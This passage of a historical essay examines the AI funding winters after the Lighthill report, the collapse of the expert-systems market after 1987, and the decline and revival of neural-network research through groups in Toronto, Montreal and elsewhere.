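One of those Americans was John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he agreed with Sutherland that Lighthill had left out AI's own scientific goal. He also answered one of Lighthill's most effective examples, an automatic aircraft landing system that control engineers had built without help from AI. McCarthy pointed out that radio signals guided the system to a straight, clear runway, and argued that an aircraft would need AI to land on a dirt strip that might have cows on it.

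Sutherland and McCarthy have the stronger argument about goals, since a science can be worth pursuing even if it doesn't help neighboring fields. But they couldn't show that the goal was within reach, and the SRC had to decide what to fund. McCarthy also conceded that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that the inventors of general problem-solving schemes had promised too much.

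The other two replies gave the council more reason to doubt. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, broadly agreed with Lighthill and thought several ideas that Sutherland credited to AI had come from elsewhere. Christopher Longuet-Higgins had helped found AI research at Edinburgh, but he valued it mainly for what it could teach people about the mind. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research, so Bushell slightly overstates the case in placing him firmly on Lighthill's side.

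The argument became public when the BBC televised Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution. Agar also found a letter to Flowers from eleven American researchers.

Even Sutherland did not want the SRC to spend a large sum at once. He thought much of Britain's basic AI research was about seven years behind that of the main American laboratories, and that the country had too few first-class researchers to spend, say, £1 million well. He recommended sending students to America and giving the best people generous support for five to seven years, including access to a PDP-10, the American computer that most AI laboratories used. Michie rejected his low opinion of British AI but wanted the same computer. So the realistic alternative to a cut was a slow expansion, which might have taken years to produce results.

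### What Britain lost and kept

The histories describe attitudes to AI after the report better than they describe funding. Howe describes a massive, decade-long loss of confidence in AI among Britain's academic establishment. Bushell says that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and many accounts claim that the government stopped supporting AI at most universities. But neither Howe nor Bushell gives a sum or names a grant that the SRC ended. Lighthill's published report doesn't supply these details either, since it has no costed recommendations and leaves out his comments on particular British groups.

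The best available figure is for staff. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, call the years after the report lean and say that by 1979 the university's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff. The main departures suggest that the report was only part of the reason:

- 1970: Gregory, another of the founders, leaves for Bristol, more than a year before Lighthill starts work.
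- 1974: After an internal review, the university combines most of its AI groups into one department and gives Michie a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins moves to Sussex, Britain's other main center for AI.
- 1977: Bernard Meltzer, the department's first head, retires.
- 1979: Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin move to a computer science group at the same university.

Howe blames the 1974 reorganization on tensions among the senior staff that an earlier reorganization had failed to calm. Some of those who left the department continued their work elsewhere in Britain, so the figure of four overstates the country's loss. A healthier budget might still have let Edinburgh replace them.

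In 1982 Lighthill claimed that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, partly by sidelining Michie. He was defending his own record, and Michie was still complaining about the report in the 1980s. But the smaller department produced important work, above all in logic programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and the computer infers answers from them. For example, given that Ann is Bob's mother and that every mother is a parent, it can name Ann as one of Bob's parents.

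In 1971, two years before the report, Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner, members of Meltzer's group, described a method of logical deduction. A restricted version of it became the basis of the programming language Prolog. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues described a Prolog compiler, which translates Prolog programs into instructions that a computer can run directly. Williams and colleagues credit the compiler with making widespread use of the language possible. It ran on the DECsystem-10, a later name for the PDP-10, so Edinburgh's researchers evidently got access to the kind of machine they had asked for.

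Alan Bundy's group then used Prolog for MECHO, a program that solved school mechanics problems written in English. It had rules for choosing which line of reasoning to try next, in direct response to the combinatorial explosion. Work on Freddy II continued until 1976, and members of its team later developed a language for describing assembly tasks to robots. Longuet-Higgins supervised the 1977 doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, who later became a leader in neural networks.

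The department also began teaching undergraduates in 1974 and published its course as a book in 1978. Before the teaching began, according to a sociologist quoted by Agar, AI had attracted hostility at Edinburgh partly because its staff did so much research and so little teaching. The courses gave the university a reason, independent of promises to sponsors, to keep the department.

### How the money came back

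Japan's Fifth Generation project helped to restore AI funding in Britain. Britain responded to it in 1983 with the Alvey program, which supported joint research on information technology by companies and universities. Howe says that Warren's version of Prolog, part of the work that had survived the lean years at Edinburgh, strongly influenced the Japanese project.

British researchers had already begun to make their case. In September 1982 they held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a practical-sounding name for much of AI. The SRC's successor accepted the findings, which became part of the Alvey programme. A month later Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill ten years before, helped write a review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

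The number of academic staff in Edinburgh's department rose from 4 to 15. In 1984 the university opened a center for speech technology, with five years of major funding from the Alvey program. Howe believes that the success of expert systems had gradually undone the damage from Lighthill's report. Alvey's design probably helped too. Lighthill had wanted researchers to work closely with industry, so an official who still agreed with him could support the program.

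Britain thus went about ten years without a major new AI program. We can learn little from this about whether other countries gained from Britain's skepticism. Michie estimated in 1973 that the American effort was already at least twenty times as large as Britain's, so the Americans hardly needed British cuts to stay ahead.

### The law behind ARPA's change

American AI had relied on a generous military sponsor, ARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Haigh explains that ARPA chose well-connected groups without a formal competition and didn't require them to deliver anything specific. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, calling the military "a wildly indulgent master".

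Haigh dates the ban on ARPA's non-military research to 1973, but the rule he describes, usually known as the Mansfield Amendment, dates from 1969. It covered research across the Defense Department, not just at ARPA, and required a direct link to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later. ARPA became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name. Haigh may have a later measure in mind, but 1973 is more plausibly when management became stricter than when the original law passed.

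Whichever date is right, Haigh attributes the law to fears during the Vietnam War that the military was gaining too much power over university research. Those fears applied to every science the Pentagon funded. The law can't have ended ARPA's support for AI by itself, since the agency began a large speech recognition program in 1971. Over time, though, ARPA attached more conditions to its funding and required a clearer military justification, while the civilian National Science Foundation funded more of the basic research.

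Lighthill may have encouraged American officials to ask harder questions. In his talk, Agar says the report set off cuts around the world, while Howe thinks it damaged confidence less in the United States than in Britain. Haigh says it is unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one British laboratory caused an international collapse. His caution seems right, because a separate cause was enough to explain the American cuts.

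### Was there a general winter?

Haigh argues that AI as a whole kept growing, though he doesn't deny that the elite laboratories lost easy access to funding. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew about 19% a year before Lighthill's report and about 23% a year after it.

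SIGART's membership grew faster than the ACM's, which rose by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, while "cybernetics" and "automata" declined. Its use had stalled in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

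These figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but much weaker evidence about research. A programmer could join SIGART to read its newsletter, and a student could join without ever getting a job in AI. Membership doesn't measure grants, computer time or discoveries. The word counts have a similar weakness because they include books that attack AI as well as books that praise it, and several such attacks appeared in this period. An American society's membership is also weak evidence about Britain.

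Defenders of the usual story can also argue that the elite laboratories had more influence than their share of the membership. They had the expensive computers, and their work set the agenda for others. At the international AI conference of 1977, which drew nearly 1,000 people, the founders of the field and their former students gave most of the nine invited papers. If funding became scarce at MIT and Stanford, some of the most ambitious experiments may have stopped even as hundreds of newcomers joined the society.

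But this argument depends on budget figures for those laboratories, which Haigh does not give. He notes that the story of a 1970s winter owes more to online summaries than to scholarly history. If ARPA's spending on AI had stayed the same from 1973 to 1978, the money per SIGART member would have fallen by almost two thirds. Many researchers could then have experienced a winter without any cut in total spending.

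## The collapse of the expert-systems market after 1987

In the early 1980s, money for AI became plentiful again in the United States, and much of it now came from companies. Unlike earlier AI research, expert systems offered these companies programs that could apparently pay for themselves.

### The boom

The best-known example was XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and somebody had to check for every order that the discs, cables and cabinets would fit together. DEC tried to write an ordinary program for this and failed, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote an expert system that began with 480 rules. One rule, which a University of Auckland page gives in approximate English, helps decide whether a particular disc can go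 into a cabinet. It applies only when the program is at the step of mounting parts in containers.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, while Middlesex University gives a figure of $25 million for XCON. Both figures depend on a guess about what DEC would have spent without the systems. But Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems explained how XCON had cut delivery times by months.

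Other companies wanted expert systems too. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) puts commercial investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Startups such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold consulting and "shells", which were expert systems without rules, to which customers added their own. Symbolics and its competitors sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers used.

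Government funding followed, partly because officials feared Japan's Fifth Generation project. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, though some of this went to chips and computer design. By 1985 the initiative had 92 projects at 60 institutions.

### The warnings of 1984

Drew McDermott described a possible AI winter at a 1984 panel, in the middle of this boom (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). He said this unease was common among researchers who had been around for more than about four years. These researchers therefore still remembered earlier disappointments, but this did little to restrain the companies and newcomers driving the boom.

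The panelists disagreed about how a collapse might happen. Roger Schank of Yale feared that large companies were forming AI groups from people who had only read a book on the subject, and that executives would complain to senior Pentagon officials when those groups disappointed them. He also thought the boom was already damaging research, because universities could not match what companies offered. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had "more money than there are scientific researchers".

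John McDermott, XCON's designer, expected customers with exaggerated hopes to become better informed rather than walk away. But when someone in the audience asked about successful systems other than his own, he named several but could not say how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shakeout among the companies, but he also expected government funding to hold steady or rise.

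### Why the market failed

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, mainly because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had caught up, while costing far less and selling to many more customers. Carnegie Group and other AI software companies then rewrote their tools in C, which ran on ordinary computers. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that Symbolics was laying off 160 people, 17% of its staff, after losing $18.1 million in one quarter. This part of the bust had little to do with disappointment in AI, since customers could now run the same kind of software on cheaper machines.

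Shells failed for a different reason. Most of the cost of an expert system came from collecting the knowledge, and customers who bought an empty shell still had to do that themselves. Senator adds that many systems handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time, so automating it would not have made doctors much more productive.

A working system was also expensive to keep up to date. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Rules were hard to change because the program chose its next step from whichever rules matched the current situation, so a new rule could affect when the old ones applied. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was so hard to change that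 DEC developed a new programming language for the system's successor.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), the team cost about $6 million a year, well below even the lower estimate of XCON's savings. DEC could afford this because it sold so many computers. A company whose system saved a tenth as much would have lost money on a team that size. The boom had also made AI specialists scarce and expensive.

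Many expert systems nevertheless worked. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up a group of the earliest commercial ones and found that most fell out of use between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. He concluded that the failures usually happened because users didn't accept the systems, developers left, companies changed their priorities, or the move from building a system to maintaining it went badly, rather than because of poor technical or economic performance. Gill calls these problems managerial, but a system that stops working when two specialists resign also has a technical weakness.

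The trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies also considered users separately from vendors, and reported that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over three years, although most of their computing departments were still skeptical. Its writers had reason to be optimistic because they served the industry, but Gill's finding that a third of the systems survived makes the claim believable. Investors had more reason to be disappointed, since forecasters had put the market at $4 billion and it turned out to be roughly a tenth of that size.

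### What fell and what did not

Some of the best-known startups lasted well beyond 1987. According to Senator, Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference Corporation was sold in 1999, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019. In Drew McDermott's worst case, every startup failed within five years, which was too pessimistic.

DARPA changed course more abruptly. Jack Schwartz, who took over the office that ran Strategic Computing in 1987, did not think AI was the next big advance and cut its funding heavily. The agency abandoned its self-driving vehicle and, according to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, ended the program's new AI spending in 1988. It funded high-performance computing for numerical work instead. Haigh points out that general budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed, and that the speech recognition projects had gone well.

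Some of the work survived DARPA's loss of interest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, whom the program had also funded, continued to develop self-driving vehicles. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) reports that in 1995 their computer steered a van for all but 52 miles of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States, while people worked the brake and accelerator. DARPA claimed that AI planning software had saved more money during the 1991 Gulf War than it had spent on AI in several decades. That was a sponsor's estimate of its own success, but if it is even roughly right, the cuts came just before some of the work produced large savings.

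Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, a year before the Lisp machine market collapsed, and reached its low point around 1999. Menzies says attendance at the main American conference was stable from 1995, so much of the decline there came before then. But attendance is a poor measure of research because the boom had filled the conferences with people who came to buy and sell. Schank had complained in 1984 about a "show for all the venture capitalists". When these visitors stopped coming, attendance would have fallen even if every researcher had kept attending.

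At its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in print as "artificial intelligence", but it then declined faster. Senator counted the paper titles containing "expert" or "knowledge" at a conference that accepted only applications already in use. Assuming no title contained both words, there were 12 among 30 papers in 1989, 11 among 16 in 1993, and 5 among 18 in 1996. Over the same years, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main research conference. Researchers seem to have dropped the subject several years before the people who built working systems did.

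Teaching held up best. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports no evidence that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left for other fields in large numbers. In 1991 two American computing societies listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should study, and gave it nine hours of lectures, as many as databases. Committees move slowly, so the 1991 decision may reflect the enthusiasm of the 1980s more than conditions after the crash. But it gave universities a lasting reason to employ people who knew AI.

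Younger researchers were more vulnerable to the bust than professors with permanent posts, who could keep working on unfashionable ideas. Grants became harder to win, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdocs, and students who never got a place could not do this work. The loss of these openings is the most likely way for the bust to have slowed research, but Haigh gives no numbers for it.

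### Did the cuts of the 1970s cause the winter?

*Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008) blames the crash partly on much earlier events. According to the summary in *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), American government funding for AI fell in the 1970s, but projects already approved continued for years, so the damage appeared five to ten years later. Presumably, fewer new projects meant that fewer new ideas were ready when the industry needed them. If this is right, a disappointment can slow research long after the money has returned.

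The dates fit the argument poorly. Histories that describe a general cut in American funding usually place it around 1973 or 1974. Five to ten years later is 1978 to 1984, when expert systems were on the rise. A crash in 1987 would require a delay of 13 or 14 years, or important cuts as late as 1977. Adding a few more years for ideas to turn into products would make the delay so flexible that the argument could explain a crash in almost any year of the 1980s.

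The size of the cuts is also unclear, and only budget figures could settle it. The rapid growth of the ACM's AI group after 1973 does not suggest a shortage of people entering the field. When an audience member at the 1984 panel asked about the end of DARPA's speech program in the 1970s, Ohlander replied that the bulk of the agency's AI program had "stayed intact", but he was repeating what others had told him and had reason to defend the agency. *AI winter*, by contrast, lists cutbacks at DARPA in 1973–74 that affected academic AI research in general.

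The field also does not seem to have been short of ideas in the 1970s, when researchers built Mycin, its shell Emycin and the first version of XCON. One funding cut even contributed to the later boom. When ARPA's money for Peter Hart's robot work at the Stanford Research Institute ran out, he moved to expert systems, where he made his name with a program for geologists. In 1983 he helped found a company to sell expert systems.

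The best evidence for Hendler's argument concerns the maintenance of rules. If programs had been able to learn rules from data, DEC might not have needed so many specialists. But the main American conference had no separate category for papers on acquiring knowledge until 1986, when there were four. More generous funding in the 1970s might have brought that research forward. Still, Schank's complaint suggests a more immediate cause. By 1984 sponsors had money for basic research but could not find enough people to do it, because companies had hired them to build products.

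Wilson reports that Hendler also named two other causes. Computers became cheap, which upset the balance of power among research groups, and AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that worked in favor of topics on which they had made less progress. The conference titles support the second explanation reasonably well, and it does not depend on a ten-year delay.

### Did the winter make AI more varied?

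Haigh argues that AI became more pluralistic during the winter, because "loss of faith in formerly dominant approaches created space for new ideas". This is the strongest claim that the bust helped research. But several ideas that prospered in the 1990s were older than the bust.

| Approach | Under way by | Later spread |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | 1972 | Statistical methods become standard in language processing by about 1992 |
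| Bayesian networks | Mid-1980s | Prominent in the leading AI textbook of 1995 |
| Behavior-based robots | 1986 | Millions of robotic vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s |
| Neural networks trained by backpropagation | 1986 | Part of ordinary AI courses by the mid-1990s |

The bust cannot have produced any of these approaches, though it may have helped them spread. Bayesian networks are the strongest example, because they directly addressed a weakness of expert systems. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, designed them to represent causes and effects, with probabilities that a program updates as new observations arrive.

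Suppose 2% of computers have a faulty disc. A warning light comes on in 90% of those computers and in 5% of the others. Among 1,000 computers, the light will be on in 18 with a faulty disc and 49 without one. If the light is on, the probability of a faulty disc is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Suppose a loose cable can also set off the light. If an engineer finds a loose cable, a network that includes both causes will give a lower probability of a faulty disc. Some expert systems also attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated it from numbers their designers had assigned arbitrarily.

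Pearl published his book on the method in 1988. Haigh quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell as saying that leading figures from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. The crash probably made them more willing to listen. But Pearl's method also solved a problem that many of them had, and it might have spread almost as fast in a prosperous field. By the early 1990s, statistical work on language also had the advantage of no longer needing a mainframe.

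Behavior-based robots were likewise a reaction to the limits of symbolic AI. Earlier robots built a model of their surroundings, planned a series of actions and then tried to carry them out. Rodney Brooks of MIT wanted robots to respond to the world directly, as insects do, without a detailed internal model. He published such a design in 1986, before the market collapsed. In 1991 he criticized the variety of work around him as "a retreat into specialized subproblems" by people who no longer talked about reproducing the whole of human intelligence.

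Case-based reasoning fits Haigh's claim better. A case-based program stores past problems with their solutions, finds the past problem most like a new one, and adapts its solution. Senator says the approach dominated the main American conference in 1990 because it seemed to offer a way around the shortcomings of expert systems. In practice, many applications retrieved similar cases without adapting their solutions. So disappointment with expert systems did redirect effort, but some of that effort went to an approach that never became central to AI.

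The spread of conferences is harder to interpret. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s. By the time total attendance recovered in the early 2010s, researchers were dividing their time among about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision. Loss of faith in a single approach could explain this, but so could the field's success. Menzies reports that in 1999 Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, warned that the field might break apart because its applications drew researchers into neighboring disciplines. Sponsors may also have contributed, since after the crash they tended to prefer specific applications to general approaches.

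Nobody has established how research money was divided before and after 1987, so we cannot tell whether Pearl's methods, for instance, gained funding or just a larger share of a smaller total. The bust probably sped up the adoption of probability in AI by a few years at most, because the ideas already existed and their advantages were becoming obvious.

### Working under other names

Companies had begun to avoid the name "AI" before the crash. At the 1984 panel, a member of a large company's AI group said that his colleagues were trying to drop the term and were replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" to keep expectations low. Ten years later, companies were avoiding the name out of embarrassment. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, recalled that the phrase had once easily won over investors but then "became poison", so companies found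 it wise to hide their use of the technology.

Much of the technology continued under other names. In the 1990s programmers called rules that automated a company's procedures "business logic", and Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. Researchers wrote proposals about decision support or optimization. The new names protected the work from AI's reputation, so counts of companies or papers under the old name exaggerate how much activity stopped.

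But the different names also separated researchers. Those in machine learning and pattern recognition had long had their own communities, and the stigma of AI gave them another reason to stay there. They could do their research well outside AI, but students and sponsors who followed only the official AI conferences would have seen less of it. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee, but few were interested.

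## Neural networks and the groups that kept working on them

Neural networks now dominate AI, but American AI laboratories did almost no work on them in the 1970s, and most machine learning researchers turned away from them again around 2000. They are the approach that skepticism is most likely to have held back.

Most of the leading groups had already given up on neural networks by the time Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book's mathematical proof, which is popularly credited with ending neural network research, was correct but covered only one simple kind of network.

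### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron, the kind of network Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s, has one layer of adjustable connections. Its output unit multiplies each input by the strength, or weight, of that input's connection and adds up the results. The output is 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt showed that his training procedure will find a set of weights that can do a task if one exists, but for some tasks none exists.

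The simplest example is exclusive-or, or XOR, for which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and the threshold is *t*, they have to meet four conditions:

- Neither input is on: 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first is on: *w*<sub>1</sub> > *t*
- Only the second is on: *w*<sub>2</sub> > *t*
- Both are on: *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *t*

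The two middle conditions imply that *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* can't be negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives a version in which the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on. It then sends −2 to the output unit, which has a threshold of 0.5.

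| Inputs | Signal from hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's own theorems were about larger problems. They studied perceptrons that received an image through a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to only a few points. A detector connected to two points can do the hidden unit's job, so such a machine can compute XOR for those two points. But a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points in a whole image is odd or even only if at least one detector is connected to every point. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had an image of 400 points, and each of its detectors was connected to at most 40.

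They also proved that these machines have trouble telling whether a figure is all in one piece. A long figure can be in two pieces that a change at either end would join, while making both changes would still leave two pieces. If no detector is wide enough to cover both ends, each change adds a fixed amount to the total at the output unit. Either amount alone has to push the total over the threshold, so both together do too, and the machine wrongly reports a single piece.

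An ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't solve them at a glance either, and that Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which turned out to be wrong, and called testing that judgement an important research problem.

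### Who had already left

Specialists knew about the limits of perceptrons years before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate them and noted that extra layers would help, but that nobody had a general method for training those layers. Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962. He admitted that a perceptron trained on a square at the left of an image would not recognize the same square at the right.

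Two of the three main American groups had left the field by the time the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could not find a reliable way to train networks with several layers, and successfully applied its single-layer method to antennas and telephone systems instead. The Stanford Research Institute's project ran out of money in 1966, and its members began building a robot controlled by symbolic AI. That left Rosenblatt, who was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

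Rosenblatt's funding had also been in trouble before the book. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his agency could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. The head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which disappeared because of the Mansfield Amendment, the law that tied military research to military needs. Their accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither of them blamed the book for Rosenblatt's funding problems.

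In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) mocked the popular story as a fairy tale in which a jealous "artificial" sister wants DARPA's money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her "natural" sister (passage reproduced on the Daily Papert website). But by their own account, the two men did want to stop money and effort from going to what they considered misleading attempts to apply neural networks.

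Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that symbolic AI's growing funding and authority led people to read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks had no future. The book's theorems did not support that reading, so he is right that something else must explain it. But his 1991 thesis adopts his branch of sociology's principle that technical superiority can never explain who wins a scientific dispute, so he could hardly have reached a different conclusion. His own evidence shows that several capable groups had tried and failed to train networks with hidden units. That was a good technical reason to leave the field, and the book made it harder to return.

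### The textbooks and the survivors

The dispute affected students long after it ended. The leading AI textbooks of 1977 and 1983 ignored or dismissed neural networks. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, shows that few people decided what such books contained. He found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, written by eight authors who all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Minsky had directed the doctoral work of three of them.

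Olazaran lists about a dozen people who continued to work on neural networks in the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and David Willshaw in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Many of them presented their work as neuroscience or psychology, which had their own journals and sponsors. Minsky exaggerated when he claimed in 1981 that his book had been too thorough and that ten years had passed without another significant paper on the subject.

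The research that revived neural networks in 1986 came from people working in the United States, even though the field had held up better in Europe. Europe's main contribution to the revival may have been training one of those researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, who studied in Edinburgh before moving to America.

### Backpropagation

Backpropagation trains a network's hidden units in four steps:

1. Run an example through the network and compare the output with the correct answer.
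2. Pass the error backward through each connection, multiplying it by the connection's weight, to get each hidden unit's share.
3. Change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Repeat with many examples.

If the output is 0.2 too high, a hidden unit with a connection of weight 0.5 gets a share of the error equal to 0.1, so its signal should fall. A unit with a connection of weight −0.25 gets −0.05, so its signal should rise. The full calculation also allows for how strongly each unit responds to a small change in its inputs, so the method needs units whose output varies smoothly. Rosenblatt's units could only be on or off, so a small change usually had no effect.

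Control engineers used similar mathematical methods in the 1950s and 1960s, and Paul Werbos described one in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis. Werbos tried to apply it to neural networks, but Olazaran writes that he met resistance to the idea. The method became popular only after David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in Nature in 1986.

Those twelve years are the best evidence that skepticism did harm. Papert himself said that the influential experiments of the 1980s ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970. He had a motive for saying so, since he wanted to portray backpropagation as obvious and its tests as toys, but the experiments were small. NETtalk, one of the best known, learned to pronounce written English. It trained for about 12 hours on a VAX, a common computer of the time, and reached 95% accuracy on its training text and 78% on new text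 by the same speaker. A patient researcher could probably have run something similar in the early 1970s.

More funding might not have been enough, since Rosenblatt and Widrow had looked for a training method when money was easier to get and had not found one. Werbos, however, had a method but couldn't interest the people who needed it. A more active field would probably have noticed him, so a reasonable guess is that skepticism delayed the spread of backpropagation by five to ten years.

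### The revival of 1986

Once the method was available, neural networks quickly came back into fashion. A meeting in California in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in Utah the next year had 160. The first large international conference, in San Diego in 1987, attracted 1,500 people, and its successor in 1988 attracted 2,200. When a speaker at the Utah meeting mentioned Widrow's 1963 work, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew him.

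Sponsors remembered the past better than the newcomers did. DARPA had largely ignored neural networks for twenty years, but in 1988 a study it had commissioned led to a proposal for an eight-year program costing $390 million. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, called the technology more important than the atom bomb. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, less than a third of the proposed yearly rate, and required comparisons with conventional methods. Its deputy director of research admitted that the program was a gamble that large networks would do well on large problems, and that no theory supported this. Large networks did eventually do well on large problems, but it took more than twenty years.

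DARPA was withdrawing from expert systems at the same time, so some effort moved from a disappointing approach to one that later worked. However, the revival of neural networks was already under way.

Neural networks first succeeded commercially at reading handwritten digits. Bell Laboratories started working on the problem in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 its technology went into commercial machines that read checks. By then, neural networks were back in the textbooks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave them one of the 27 chapters in their standard 1995 text.

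### Out of favor again

Despite this success, Haigh says neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. In the late 1990s many machine learning researchers switched to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap between them. Support vector machines needed less tuning than neural networks, and training them always found the best solution to the underlying mathematical problem. They were often a sensible choice given the small datasets and slow computers of the time. So competition from a strong rival had a lot to do with neural networks losing favor the second time, as it did the first.

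Four groups that continued became especially important:

- **Toronto:** Hinton moved there from Carnegie Mellon in 1987, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in President Reagan's missile defense program.
- **Montreal:** Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on the check reader at Bell Laboratories, founded a laboratory there in 1993.
- **New York:** Yann LeCun, another of the check reader's creators, moved to New York University. He had developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights all over an image. They can therefore detect a feature wherever it appears, which Rosenblatt's machine could not do.
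- **Lugano, Switzerland:** Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on networks that process sequences. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a design that can retain information over many steps.

Universities paid these men's salaries, which gave them some protection from changes in fashion. In Canada they also had an unusual sponsor.

### The Canadian program

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) brings scientists together to work on basic questions for years at a time. It started a program on AI and robotics in 1983, which helped bring Hinton to Toronto. In 2004 it started a second program, on neural computation and perception, with Hinton as director. Bengio and LeCun joined, so its network extended beyond Canada.

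According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's (2021) summary of research on Montreal, CIFAR is publicly funded and its grants are not tied to commercial goals. Researchers could therefore work together on large questions for a long time without promising a product. Bengio's group could not have continued without government money, according to the summary. It does not give the size of the CIFAR program, so we can't tell how much Canada spent to keep this research going.

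The summary also treats the period from the early 1990s to 2016 as a single phase, which makes CIFAR's role look more continuous than it was. The program on neural computation started several years after neural networks had lost favor for the second time. Until then, the groups had to rely mainly on other grants and their universities. The program probably helped most by giving scattered researchers regular contact and some public recognition when few other people were interested in their work.

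These groups were insulated from the skepticism, but it still affected them. Hinton had studied neural networks in Edinburgh when most AI researchers dismissed them. LeCun and Bengio had seen a working product fail to win over their colleagues. All three knew why earlier networks had failed, and much of their research tried to fix those problems. Canada's advantage came from funding people who had seen the disappointments and disagreed with the usual conclusion drawn from them.

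Such patience is easy to overrate because we remember the protected groups that succeeded. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in the 1980s to give a computer everyday knowledge, also survived the AI winter with long-term support, but it did not transform AI as neural networks did. An industrial consortium paid for it until 1994, and a private company then took it over. Haigh reports that Cyc has grown to 30 million rules but has not achieved Lenat's grand vision.

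### How much earlier could AlexNet have come?

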